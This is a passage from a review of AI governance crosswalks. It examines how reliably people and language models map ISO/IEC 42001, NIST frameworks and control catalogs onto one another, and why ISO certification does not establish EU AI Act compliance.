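Soldani (2026) found similar errors in his own *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. The handbook, a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, includes a crosswalk from its recommended safeguards to 17 outside frameworks. When Soldani checked the references in August 2026, he had to correct the ISO/IEC 42001 clause numbers in seven rows of a table that now has 14. He says "a link checker cannot see" these mistakes because the rows cite clause numbers instead of web addresses.

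In the same check, Soldani also failed to notice that a newer edition had replaced an IEEE standard on software verification, though he confirmed that the standard's identifier was correct. He corrected this in November.

The crosswalk also cites control numbers from Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, which Soldani couldn't check because the standard is behind a paywall. He labels those numbers "UNVERIFIED" and advises readers to compare them with their own copy before using them in an audit. This is good practice because it shows users which column needs checking, and few crosswalks do anything like it.

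Correcting a clause number doesn't guarantee a good link. Soldani's table links human approval of an agent's work to clause 8.4, now correctly listed as the clause on AI system impact assessment. But a person can approve a software change without assessing how an AI system affects anyone. Soldani calls the table a starting point and says that mapping is a matter of interpretation.

### Agreement between human mappers

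Butt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside their team has repeated the UGAF-ITS mapping, and they call a study of how well labelers agree their "immediate next step". Two governance practitioners will each use the published instructions to label the same 30 obligations, ten from each framework. The researchers will calculate Cohen's kappa for the subject area, the type of obligation, and whether it applies in the vehicle, at the roadside or in the cloud. They are aiming for at least 0.70, and say the crosswalk needs revision if the labels prove unstable.

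This study would be useful, but it would test only the labels. The merging happens later, in the three tests. Two practitioners could both put an obligation under data governance and still disagree about whether it requires the same action as another obligation. The worked example shows that this decision can split a control in two.

Thirty obligations is also a small sample. If the eight subject areas were equally common and the practitioners reached a kappa of exactly 0.70, the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.52 to 0.88, which is compatible with anything from moderate to excellent agreement.

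A more direct study would have two people apply the intent and strictness tests to the same pairs of obligations. The catalog's 17 data governance obligations form 95 pairs between frameworks, and both people could probably judge all of them in a day or two. They should work from the original text of each framework, since an error in the researchers' one-sentence summaries might mislead both of them in the same way.

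Published agreement figures of this kind seem to be rare in AI governance. Butt and colleagues compare 12 other approaches and list how each was validated. The list includes case studies, database queries, and comparisons with experts, but not agreement between people who mapped the same documents independently. Their review wasn't systematic, so it could have missed a study that measured such agreement.

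The closest examples in their review measure how well software matches people, not whether two people would link the same clause to the same control. One tool, PASTA, uses language models to judge whether AI systems comply with five policies, and its rankings correlated with experts' at 0.626 or higher, where 1 would be a perfect match. Another study compared AI-assisted documentation for the AI Act with the views of three legal experts.

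Dhiman's taxonomy covers the same three frameworks as UGAF-ITS and also arrives at eight subject areas, which Dhiman describes as convergent with those in UGAF-ITS but independently derived. However, Dhiman discusses UGAF-ITS in detail, so the comparison isn't blind. Agreement on eight broad headings would also be much easier to reach than agreement on where 154 obligations belong. The two works disagree on at least one important point. When the frameworks differ on risk, Butt and colleagues choose the strictest rule, while Dhiman keeps each framework's result separate.

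## Control mappings written by language models

Mapping a large catalog by hand takes weeks. The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) has 243 control objectives, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* page. Mapping them to the 72 subcategories of the AI RMF means considering 17,496 possible pairs. At a minute per pair, this would take one person more than seven working weeks, and a second independent mapper would need the same time. A language model can fill in the table in minutes and give a plausible reason for every row. Voicu argues that for many organisations the volume of work makes automation the only viable option.

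The reasons a language model gives for its links can be useful, but they are as fluent for odd links as for good ones, so users need another way to test the table. In the NIST-hosted crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, a reader who finds an odd link can see that nobody has justified it.

### How people prompt a model to map

Some researchers show the model one pair of elements at a time and ask for a yes or no. Others, including Voicu, show it one control and ask for its category, which takes far fewer queries.

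Ren (2025), in *Comparing and Contrasting Security Standards Using Large Language Models*, compared revisions of NIST's SP 800-53 catalog in two steps. As in one of IBM's methods for Nexus, software first searched for controls with similar meanings. A language model then labelled and explained how they were related. This is efficient, but any match the search misses never reaches the model. Ren found that the model identified most changes, even subtle ones, but tended to omit details when a control had changed a lot, and sometimes interpreted the text too literally. Two editions of one catalog are also among the easiest documents to map, because they share so much wording.

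*NIST IR 8477 STRM Mapping* is a much more detailed set of instructions written for Anthropic's coding agent. For each row, the agent must choose one of NIST's set theory relationships, a rationale and a confidence level, and write an explanation. It then calculates a strength score with a fixed formula that starts at 10 for "equal", 7 for "subset of" or "superset of", and 4 for "intersects with", and subtracts points for lower confidence or for comparing only the wording. A person must review every row and log the reason for each change.

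The formula makes scores repeatable, but the scores add no information to the other columns. Some of the instructions could also lead the model to overstate matches. Confidence is "high" by default, and the template for explanations ends with an objective that both controls share, so the model must supply one even for a weak pair. The instructions also include the figure that about 43% of rows in observed mappings were "equal", whereas the Secure Controls Framework has no "equal" rows for clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001.

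One of the rules for chaining links wrongly treats A and C as unrelated whenever A and B are unrelated, regardless of how B relates to C. For example, two-factor login (A) and closing former employees' accounts (B) have nothing in common, but a broad control on computer access (C) includes both. A model that follows this rule perfectly will make the same mistake in every such case.

### Sorting 20 AI controls by function

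In July 2026, Voicu published a test of a language model on 20 AICM controls. The model had to classify them using FAIR-CAM, an extension of the FAIR risk model that sorts controls by what they do:

- **Loss event controls** prevent, detect or respond to harmful events.
- **Variance management controls** find and correct weaknesses in other controls.
- **Decision support controls** set expectations and help people make decisions about risk.

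The AICM groups controls by subject instead, which makes the task harder than it looks. Under FAIR-CAM, a control that requires an organisation to define policies for securing its training pipeline is decision support, because a policy sets expectations and doesn't itself stop an attack. But the control sounds like prevention.

Voicu ran five checks, borrowing from psychometrics, which has long had to validate tests without an answer key.

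| Check | What it tests | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Whether the model agrees with experts beyond chance | Kappa of 0.924 across three model runs and one expert; 0.847 between model and expert | Pass |
| Consistency | Whether each label exists in FAIR-CAM and sits under the right heading | No violations of 82 rules | Pass |
| Convergent validity | Whether a different mapping method gives the same label | Same label for 7 of 11 controls; kappa of 0.463 | Fail |
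| Adversarial discrimination | Whether the model can tell apart controls with similar wording but different functions | 3 of 8 pairs | Fail |
| Stability and sensitivity | Whether labels survive rewording but change when the meaning does | 79% survived rewording; the model detected every intended change of meaning | Marginal |

Organisations set their own thresholds for these verdicts based on how they will use the mapping. The checks improve on a single accuracy figure. Few hand-made crosswalks for AI have gone through any of them.

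### What the kappa of 0.924 measures

The highest figure in the table is mostly a measure of how well the model agrees with itself. Three model runs and one expert make four raters, who form six pairs. Three of those pairs compare the model with itself, and the other three compare it with the expert. If the three runs gave identical labels, the average is:

$$\frac{3 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.847}{6} \approx 0.924$$

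Fleiss' kappa, the statistic Voicu used, is usually close to the average across pairs, though not identical to it. The match suggests that the runs were identical or nearly so. Adding more runs would raise the figure further. With ten identical runs and the same expert, the average would be 0.97, but the extra runs would provide no new evidence about whether the labels were right.

The relevant figure is therefore the kappa of 0.847, which is still good. The model and the expert probably agreed on 18 of the 20 controls. If so, the 95% interval for their rate of agreement runs from about 70% to 97%, which corresponds to a kappa between roughly 0.54 and 0.96. Voicu's 90% interval for the combined figure is much narrower, from 0.873 to 0.975, and doesn't include 0.847.

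The expert also supplied only the domain, so this comparison tests a choice among three broad options. The model could have confused prevention with detection without lowering its score, because both belong to the loss event domain.

Voicu compares the model with the level of agreement between qualified people, which can't be measured with only one expert. If two experts would typically reach 0.65 on this task, the model's 0.847 is excellent, but if they would reach 0.95, the model is worse than a second expert. Voicu says the model did better than many expert panels do on ambiguous tasks, but no panel attempted this task.

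Expert agreement can be low. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), raters scored 15 controls in each of two projects from 0 to 3 and gave the same score only 60% of the time. Their kappa was 0.41, or 0.73 with a weighting that penalises large differences most. The raters scored controls rather than mapping them, so these results don't provide a baseline for FAIR-CAM, but they show why one is needed.

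### How 85% accuracy can hide a kappa of 0.4

Voicu warns that a model can have an accuracy of 85% and a kappa of only 0.4 if most controls belong to one category. In this invented example, an expert and a model sort 100 controls into policies and everything else.

| | Expert: policy | Expert: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: policy | 78 | 7 | 85 |
| Model: other | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

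The model's labels match the reference labels on 85 of the 100 controls, but about 75 would match by chance, so kappa is 0.40. The model correctly identifies only half of the 14 controls that aren't policies. Labelling every control a policy would give 86 matches, one more than the model.

The model does better than chance, since labelling controls "other" at random 15% of the time would find only about two of the 14. But if those 14 are the controls that block attacks, a company that relied on the table would have the wrong label for half of its defences.

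The categories must be very uneven in size to produce these figures. If the larger of two categories contained only 60% of the controls, 85% accuracy would give a kappa of about 0.69.

### What fixed rules can catch

The model passed all 82 structural rules, so it didn't invent any FAIR-CAM categories. This check takes little effort and is worth running on hand-made tables too, since UGAF-ITS contains Annex A numbers that don't exist. But it can't catch a real category applied to the wrong control, so a model that labelled everything "governance" would pass.

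*AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes links between security standards. The system accepts a link only if both identifiers exist, the relationship type is allowed, and the link is consistent with NIST's published references. It flags any other link as a probable hallucination.

The last rule is safe, but it prevents the model from adding a correct link that NIST hasn't published. Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues compared seven of the framework's own mappings with NIST's references, and four matched exactly. The other three led to different controls in the same family. The researchers don't count these as errors, but a strict version of their rule would reject all three as hallucinations.

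### Is the chained reference correct?

To check convergent validity, Voicu followed published mappings from the AICM to the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security safeguards, and from there to FAIR-CAM. Only 11 of the 20 controls had published mappings for both steps. The model's label matched the label from those mappings for seven of the 11, or 64%, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 85%.

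Voicu attributes the four mismatches to ambiguity in how different crosswalks interpret a control. They could also be errors by the model or in the chain, which can fail even when each link is reasonable. For example, a policy on training pipelines might link to a CIS safeguard for secure software, which FAIR-CAM might count as prevention. The chain would then lead to the policy being classified as prevention, which is the mistake Voicu wants the model to avoid.

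If the expert and the model disagreed on only two of the 20 controls, they must have agreed on at least two of the four where the chain's label differed from the model's. On those controls, the chain's label also differs from the expert's. The "fail" is therefore probably at least partly a failure of the chain, assuming that both comparisons used the three broad domains, as the kappas suggest. Publishing all three labels for the four controls would settle whether it is.

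The Cloud Security Alliance publishes direct mappings from the AICM to NIST's Generative AI Profile and ISO/IEC 42001. These may be a better reference for checking a model's AICM mappings because they avoid the intermediate step, though they also depend on judgement.

### Similar wording, different function

The model told apart only three of eight pairs of controls with near-identical descriptions. In each pair, one control assesses threats and the other resists them. A company that confuses the two may believe it is blocking attacks on its models when it is only monitoring for them.

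With only eight pairs, the 95% interval for the model's success rate runs from about 14% to 69%, which is too wide to show whether it succeeds on most such pairs. Voicu also chose the pairs to be difficult, and it isn't clear how many of the AICM's 243 controls are close to this boundary. Voicu says human reviewers would notice the difference immediately, which is plausible, but nobody tested reviewers on the same pairs.

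The model did much better when the edits were larger. It changed its label every time Voicu edited a description in a way that should have changed the classification, for example by replacing "establish policies" with "implement automated configuration scanning". It seems to respond well to obvious changes of activity but to miss subtler ones when most of the wording stays the same.

Rewording a control without changing its meaning changed the model's label about one time in five. At that rate, around 50 of the AICM's 243 controls would get a different label if reworded. Running the model again on the same text wouldn't reveal this, since repeated runs seem to have agreed almost perfectly. A better test is to paraphrase each control a few times and have a person review those whose labels change.

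### When a model fills in a whole link table

In Voicu's test, each control gets one category. A crosswalk usually needs many links per element, and there is less evidence on how well models write those. The best evidence comes from software supply chain security, where *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) mapped 203 ATT&CK techniques to 73 security tasks that might mitigate them, for a total of 14,819 possible pairs.

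Hamer and colleagues first tried three models on a sample of 150 pairs. Two researchers had mapped the sample independently and then resolved their disagreements. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini matched the agreed answers on 82% of the pairs and cost 3% as much as the other models, so Hamer and colleagues used it for the full table, where it produced 2,259 links.

The 82% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because the model linked only about 15% of all pairs. If the researchers linked the same share of their sample, a table with no links would have matched theirs on 85% of pairs, and the model's kappa would be about 0.3. The actual kappa could be higher or lower, depending on how many links the researchers made.

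Besides using the model, Hamer and colleagues chained published mappings together, worked through ATT&CK's own list of mitigations, and extracted links from 106 reports about three major attacks. They kept only the 235 links that at least three of the four methods produced. At most about one in ten of the model's links were kept. The others weren't necessarily wrong, because two of the other methods produced few links in total.

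Agreement between the four methods was very low. Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Your ATs to Ts*, report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.1, where 0 is chance level. They take this as evidence that the methods complement each other, but one would also expect a low alpha if some of the methods produced mostly bad links.

People agreed much more closely when they worked from a shortlist. For an update in August 2026, two researchers independently checked 437 links that had failed the three-method rule but had support from the attack reports and at least one other method. Their kappa was 0.85, and the process added only 79 of the links to the mapping. So a link can fail a careful reading even when two methods support it and one of them is manual.

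Models can agree closely with people when the elements being mapped are concrete. In *A Transfer Learning Approach* (2026), people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 3,060 possible links between Windows settings and requirements in IEC 62443, a security standard for industrial systems. They agreed on 95.6%. The labels were split fairly evenly between "yes" and "no", so kappa would be about 0.91 if people used each label as often as Gemini did. On the "maybe" cases, agreement fell to 73.4%. Links between AI governance outcomes and controls are probably more like the "maybe" cases, because many are partial or conditional.

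### Five models comparing the same policies

The choice of model can also change a crosswalk. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) gave five models the same prompts to compare pairs of AI policy documents under 15 headings, such as data quality and transparency. For each heading, the models wrote summaries and scored the similarity of the two documents from 0 to 5. The scores differed considerably between models, especially on labelling AI-generated content.

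Results from the full process might vary even more, because all five models worked from passages that ChatGPT-5.2 had already extracted and sorted under the headings. Their outputs therefore could not differ in which passages were grouped together, which is the main decision in an ordinary crosswalk.

Three AI safety researchers also scored two of the document pairs, and the models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average. Semitsu and colleagues describe agreement between the researchers as high, but the researchers' published scores differ from each other by an average of 0.6 points for one pair and 1.0 for the other. On security, for example, they gave the second pair scores of 0, 2 and 3. The models' scores were further from the researchers' scores than those were from each other, but by less than "high agreement" suggests. The researchers had also seen summaries and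 a comparison before scoring, which may have brought their scores closer together.

Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models or taking a majority vote. This should remove mistakes that only one model makes, but it won't remove those the models share, such as matching two controls because both mention "impact".

### Judging compliance is a related task

More studies have tested whether models can judge if a system or policy meets a requirement. This task involves some of the same skills as mapping, but the model compares a requirement with a description of what someone has done.

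In *PASTA*, Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to compare descriptions of AI systems with laws. Three legal experts rated 324 pairs, each containing one section of a description and one article of the EU AI Act or California's privacy law. They scored from 0 to 5 how relevant the section was to the article and how serious any violation was.

PASTA's relevance scores are closer to mapping than its violation scores are, and they matched the experts' median scores better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.761 compared with 0.626 for violations. Spearman correlation measures how similarly two raters rank items, so a tool that scored everything a point too low could still correlate perfectly.

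PASTA's violation scores were within one point of the experts' scores 94% of the time, but low scores were common, so a tool that always answered 0 would probably do well too. PASTA tended to underrate the serious violations, which matter most. Yang and colleagues also chose the sections that PASTA had given the highest violation scores, so the sample wasn't random.

The experts agreed moderately with each other, with intraclass correlations of 0.594 for violations and 0.639 for relevance. Adding PASTA as a fourth rater raised these to 0.625 and 0.661. PASTA's scores therefore tend to be near the middle of the group, which is useful but doesn't make them right. Butt and colleagues attribute the 0.626 to a study with 12 participants, but it comes from the three lawyers. The 12 participants tested how easy the tool was to use.

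Speed and cost are strong practical reasons to use such a tool for a first draft. The experts took 8.7 hours each on average, which costs $435 at their hourly rate. PASTA checks a full system description against five laws in under two minutes for about $3.

Results elsewhere vary widely. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), ten models judged 120 excerpts of documentation against the EU AI Act, and the weakest model's agreement with experts was a kappa of 0.624. Some models were more lenient than the experts.

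*Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (2026) reports worse results on a German security standard. The best model correctly classified how fully an organisation had implemented a requirement only 32% of the time. The models could find relevant passages but couldn't distinguish a mention of a safeguard from proof that it was in place. Voicu's model had a similar problem with controls that shared a subject but had different functions.

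### Which models the evidence covers

| Study | Models named | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Hamer and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mapping |
| *A Transfer Learning Approach* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mapping |
| Semitsu and colleagues | Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 Next 80B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron Nano 3 30B | Comparing policies |
| Voicu | None | Classifying controls |
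| Yang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Judging compliance |
| *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, gpt-oss-120b and others | Judging compliance |

*Towards the Development of an LLM-Based Methodology for Automated Security Profiling* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.4, the newest models in this group of studies, to draft decisions about security controls for a synthetic system under Ukrainian rules. Experts found the results satisfactory, but they rated finished drafts without first making their own decisions.

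None of these results comes from the leading models of late 2026, which may well make fewer mistakes, so GPT-4o-mini's error rates are a poor guide to what a company would get today. Voicu doesn't name the model behind the July results, so readers can't tell how outdated they are. But the test is open source, and anyone could run it on a current model, preferably with at least two experts and many more than eight near-identical pairs.

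## Whether a mapping to ISO/IEC 42001 shows compliance with the EU AI Act

A mapping to ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't show that a company complies with the EU AI Act, even if every link is correct and the company has a certificate. The mapping can still help the company find relevant evidence it already has.

The Act's most demanding rules apply to high-risk AI systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). Others serve purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Most duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a system or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

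Suppose a certified company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its compliance officer might reason as follows:

1. A crosswalk links a duty in the Act to an ISO/IEC 42001 control.
2. The company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.
3. The company therefore has the control in place, and it works.
4. The control does everything the duty requires.
5. The company therefore meets the duty for its ranking software.

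The first two statements can be true while the other three are false.

### Where the argument breaks

A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may not have a control listed in the mapping, because the standard lets it exclude Annex A controls. The company can also limit the scope of its management system, so the certificate might cover the team that runs customer support chatbots but not the hiring product. Even a control within scope can lapse between audits. According to Dhiman, certificates typically last three years with annual surveillance audits, so the company could release its software 11 months after an auditor's last visit.

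Even a control that works may meet only part of the duty, as the risk management and human oversight examples below show.

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), which assesses a facial emotion recognition system, warns against the final step of the argument, from a claim about an organisation to a claim about its product. It notes that ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, not a technical specification for individual AI systems. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) similarly argues that an organisation can comply with ISO standards and still deploy a system that is biased or unsafe in a particular setting. It also criticises the Act's own conformity assessments as document-based and episodic, so legal conformity doesn't prove safety either.

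The certificate may also belong to the wrong company. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces Article 25. Under that article, a business becomes the provider if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system or adapts an ordinary AI system for a high-risk purpose. A recruitment agency that rebrands the ranking software takes on the provider's duties, and the original developer's certificate is no evidence of how the agency operates.

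Having a quality management system is only one of the 12 provider duties in Article 16. The others include putting the AI system through a conformity assessment before sale, signing an EU declaration of conformity, and affixing the CE marking. There is little reason for an international standard for managing AI to include these steps.

### Risk management under Article 9

Article 9 of the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 both require an organisation to assess and reduce risks, so a crosswalk should link them, but they differ in several ways.

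| | Article 9 of the AI Act | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One high-risk AI system | The AI systems within the management system's scope |
| What counts as a risk | Risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | The "effect of uncertainty", which can be positive or negative |
| How to reduce risks | Remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, control what remains, and inform deployers | The organisation chooses its own methods |
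| How to test | Before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance | The organisation defines its own measures and criteria, under a control it can exclude |
| What else it requires | Considering likely harm to under-18s and other vulnerable groups | Addressing opportunities, internal audits and management reviews |

ISO/IEC 42001 deliberately leaves much open. According to its introduction, the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and organisations can draw on other frameworks and their own experience. This makes sense for a standard that any organisation can use, but it means two certified companies may manage the same risk very differently.

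For the ranking software, a company might measure the difference in shortlisting rates between men and women. Article 9 requires it to set a threshold before testing, such as a maximum difference of three percentage points. A company could have a thorough risk register and a treatment plan, both useful evidence for its ISO audit, without setting a threshold for this product.

The register would still be a good start. Dhiman notes that ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment where a system could have a high impact on individuals, groups or society, and this should reveal many of the risks that Article 9 covers. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) finds that the standard includes essential elements for the Act's risk and quality management duties, but cites earlier work showing that it doesn't directly address specific EU requirements. NIST would label this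 relationship "intersects with".

As with Article 10's data rules, meeting Article 9 doesn't show that a provider conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, because the provider could still neglect its other AI systems or never carry out an internal audit.

### Human oversight under Article 14

Human oversight is a weaker match. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

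- understand its capabilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, using a "stop" button or something similar

None of the 38 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has human oversight in its title. Dhiman links Article 14 to "Annex A oversight controls" but doesn't give their numbers. The closest text is probably the Annex B guidance on setting objectives for responsible use, which suggests having human reviewers who check a system's output and have the authority to override it. This partly matches the fourth item on the list. However, the guidance concerns how an organisation uses an AI system, while Article 14 concerns how a provider designs one.

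Suppose the company's policy lets recruiters override any ranking. That would be good evidence for an ISO auditor. But if the software deletes the lowest-ranked applications before a recruiter sees them, recruiters can't override those decisions.

Article 26 separately requires the deployer, in this case the employer using the software, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider's certificate contains no information about the employer's staff. ISO/IEC 42001 also has no equivalent to Article 14's rule for remote biometric identification systems, under which at least two people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

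The standard is broader in other respects. It applies to companies that only use AI and to systems that aren't high-risk, so an internal chatbot for booking meeting rooms could fall within its scope but outside Article 14.

### Differences that better links can't remove

A more detailed crosswalk could identify the missing threshold or override button, and the company could then add them. But it couldn't remove the differences Dhiman finds between the documents in legal status, in what they govern and in how they define risk.

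The Act is binding, with fines of up to 7% of global turnover, while ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary. A certificate is some evidence that a company keeps records a regulator might want to see, but it can't prove that a particular product meets the Act's requirements. Dhiman therefore goes slightly too far in calling it a "category error" to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence of compliance with the law.

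One activity may need two records because ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act govern different things. A company-wide policy on checking training data might satisfy an ISO auditor. Article 10 of the Act also requires the provider to check the data used to develop the ranking software itself, so the provider needs a record for that system too.

The definitions of risk matter for a bank's credit-scoring system, for example. Annex III lists credit scoring, so Dhiman treats the system as legally high-risk even if the bank's own measurements show little remaining risk.

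Dhiman claims that one shared set of controls reduces duplicated work, but hasn't yet tested this in the field. Dhiman proposes testing it on a portfolio of real systems, comparing the number of duplicated controls and detected gaps with those at a company that handles each framework separately.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The EU formally connects technical standards to its laws through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it accurately reflects the law.

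A provider that follows a cited standard has a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers. Authorities can still challenge the provider, but they have to prove that it doesn't comply. The standard includes an annex that maps those requirements to its clauses, which is effectively a crosswalk with legal force.

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have this status under the AI Act. The European Commission says the standard's goals and definitions "are not aligned" with the quality management system the Act requires, so it requested a new standard. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*, an earlier study by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, found that the international standards then under consideration partially covered the Act.

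CEN's adoption of the standard as EN ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the Act, though it could cause confusion on this point. The contents list of the European edition shows no annex mapping the standard to the Act.

The first standard written for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. Dhiman's paper predates that decision, but its conclusion about ISO/IEC 42001 still holds because the standard the Commission cited was EN 18286.

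| Part of the Act | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17, quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Article 9, risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, open for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Article 12, logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft at the enquiry stage since May 2026, with a listed publication date of May 2027 |

The two drafts are CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1*. Luxembourg's government standards site, Portail Qualité, lists both as under development. An earlier title for *prEN 18229-1* also included transparency and human oversight, but its scope now mentions only logging, so those subjects will presumably need a separate standard. Following EN 18286 creates no presumption that a provider meets Article 9 or Article 14.

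Harmonised standards can also affect who assesses a product. Some EU product laws let manufacturers avoid a third-party assessment if they apply harmonised standards. For products containing high-risk AI, manufacturers can use this option only if they have also applied harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't count towards this condition.

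### Two crosswalks in one draft

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, contains an ordinary crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 and a legal one to the Act. Comparing the two tables shows why the Commission wanted a new standard, though the published version may differ from the draft.

The draft defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, so its whole management system is designed for legal compliance. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, helps an organisation pursue its own objectives responsibly while also meeting its obligations.

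The ordinary crosswalk mostly matches broad headings, such as "Planning" with "Planning". It leaves the ISO column blank for the draft's strategy for regulatory compliance and for its part on operation and control, which includes changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

Article 17(1) contains 13 lettered requirements, and the legal crosswalk links each to parts of the draft. Four of the 13 link only to parts with no matching ISO clause:

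- a strategy for regulatory compliance
- technical specifications
- post-market monitoring
- reporting serious incidents

A company relying on its ISO/IEC 42001 work should probably check these four first.

The figure of four is only a rough guide to the size of the gap, because the ordinary crosswalk covers the main ISO clauses but leaves out Annex A, which includes controls on monitoring and communicating incidents. The crosswalk also misses at least one close connection. A note elsewhere in the draft describes a subclause as a modified version of ISO's guidance on reporting concerns.

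Some matches are looser than they appear. The crosswalk links the draft's clause on product realisation to ISO's clause on operation, but their content only partly overlaps. The draft's clause covers design, verification and data management, while the headings in ISO's clause are operational planning, risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment.

The legal crosswalk records conditions and gaps more clearly than most of the voluntary crosswalks discussed earlier. It links Article 17's requirement for a risk management system to a clause in the draft, but adds the condition that the system must comply with Article 9. It also marks Article 17(2), on adapting the quality management system to the provider's size, as "Not covered".

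Even this crosswalk can lose its legal effect. CEN-CENELEC warns that the presumption of conformity lasts only while the Official Journal lists the standard, and advises users to check the latest list frequently.

### The law can change under a crosswalk

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, such as applicant-ranking software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Legislators said compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, partly because standards were prepared late.

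The Omnibus also deleted Article 10(5), which allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data to detect bias. Article 4a now contains this permission and extends it to deployers and to other AI systems and models. The merged transport catalog by Butt and colleagues keeps a special extension for Article 10(5), so it now refers to a deleted paragraph. Someone who updates only the article number will miss the permission's broader scope.

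### Laws that recognise other frameworks

Legislators can decide that complying with one document counts as complying with another. Under the amended AI Act, high-risk systems that meet the relevant conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Banks and other financial institutions fulfil the AI Act's duty to monitor high-risk systems by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. Neither rule makes compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 count as compliance with the AI Act.

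According to Dhiman, Colorado's original AI Act, SB 24-205, recognised both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence. A company accused of breaking the law normally has to prove such a defence itself, whereas the EU's presumption puts the burden of proof on the authorities. Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026, so a company relying on an old description of it could misjudge its legal position.

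If a law gives this kind of defence to companies that follow the AI RMF, a company that follows a catalog mapped to the AI RMF would still have to show that it follows the AI RMF itself.

### Zero gaps and 17 gaps on the same page

Vendors often summarise crosswalks with a coverage percentage, which can be misleading. The Art of Service's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 vs NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5* is an example, although it compares the standard with NIST's catalog of security controls rather than the AI Act.

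| Figure on the page | What it appears to count |
|---|---|
| 254 controls mapped | Individual links |
| 71 controls mapped | Not explained, though the page says the standard has 38 controls |
| 0 gaps | Not explained |
| 17 gaps | Parts of ISO/IEC 42001 with no link |
| 82% coverage | Parts of ISO/IEC 42001 with at least one proposed link, before review |

The figure of 254 can't be a count of ISO controls. The page shows what it calls 20 of the 254 mapped controls, but these are 20 links from six ISO clauses. The 71 may include clauses as well as controls, but the page describes them as 71 out of 38.

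Five of the 17 gaps are in clauses 0 to 3 and the informative annexes, which contain no requirements. Clauses 0 to 3 contain the introduction, scope, references and definitions. The page counts these five as gaps even though its header reports none.

The 82% also applies in only one direction. SP 800-53 has 1,014 controls by the vendor's count, so the 254 links could cover at most 25% of the catalog, and the true figure is lower because several links lead to the same control. A claim that 82% of ISO/IEC 42001 maps to the AI Act would have the same problem, because a provider needs to know how much of the Act it meets.

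The Art of Service does disclose, lower on the page, that the 82% comes from unreviewed links. It offers a reviewed crosswalk for $299 but hasn't published a reviewed percentage for this pair, on the grounds that "reporting an unreviewed number would be worse than reporting none". That is a good policy, but displaying the 82% at the top of the page contradicts it.

### Do crosswalks mislead people in practice?

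No published audit, enforcement case or user study seems to measure how often crosswalks mislead people into thinking they comply with a law. The Act's high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so there can't yet be enforcement cases about them.

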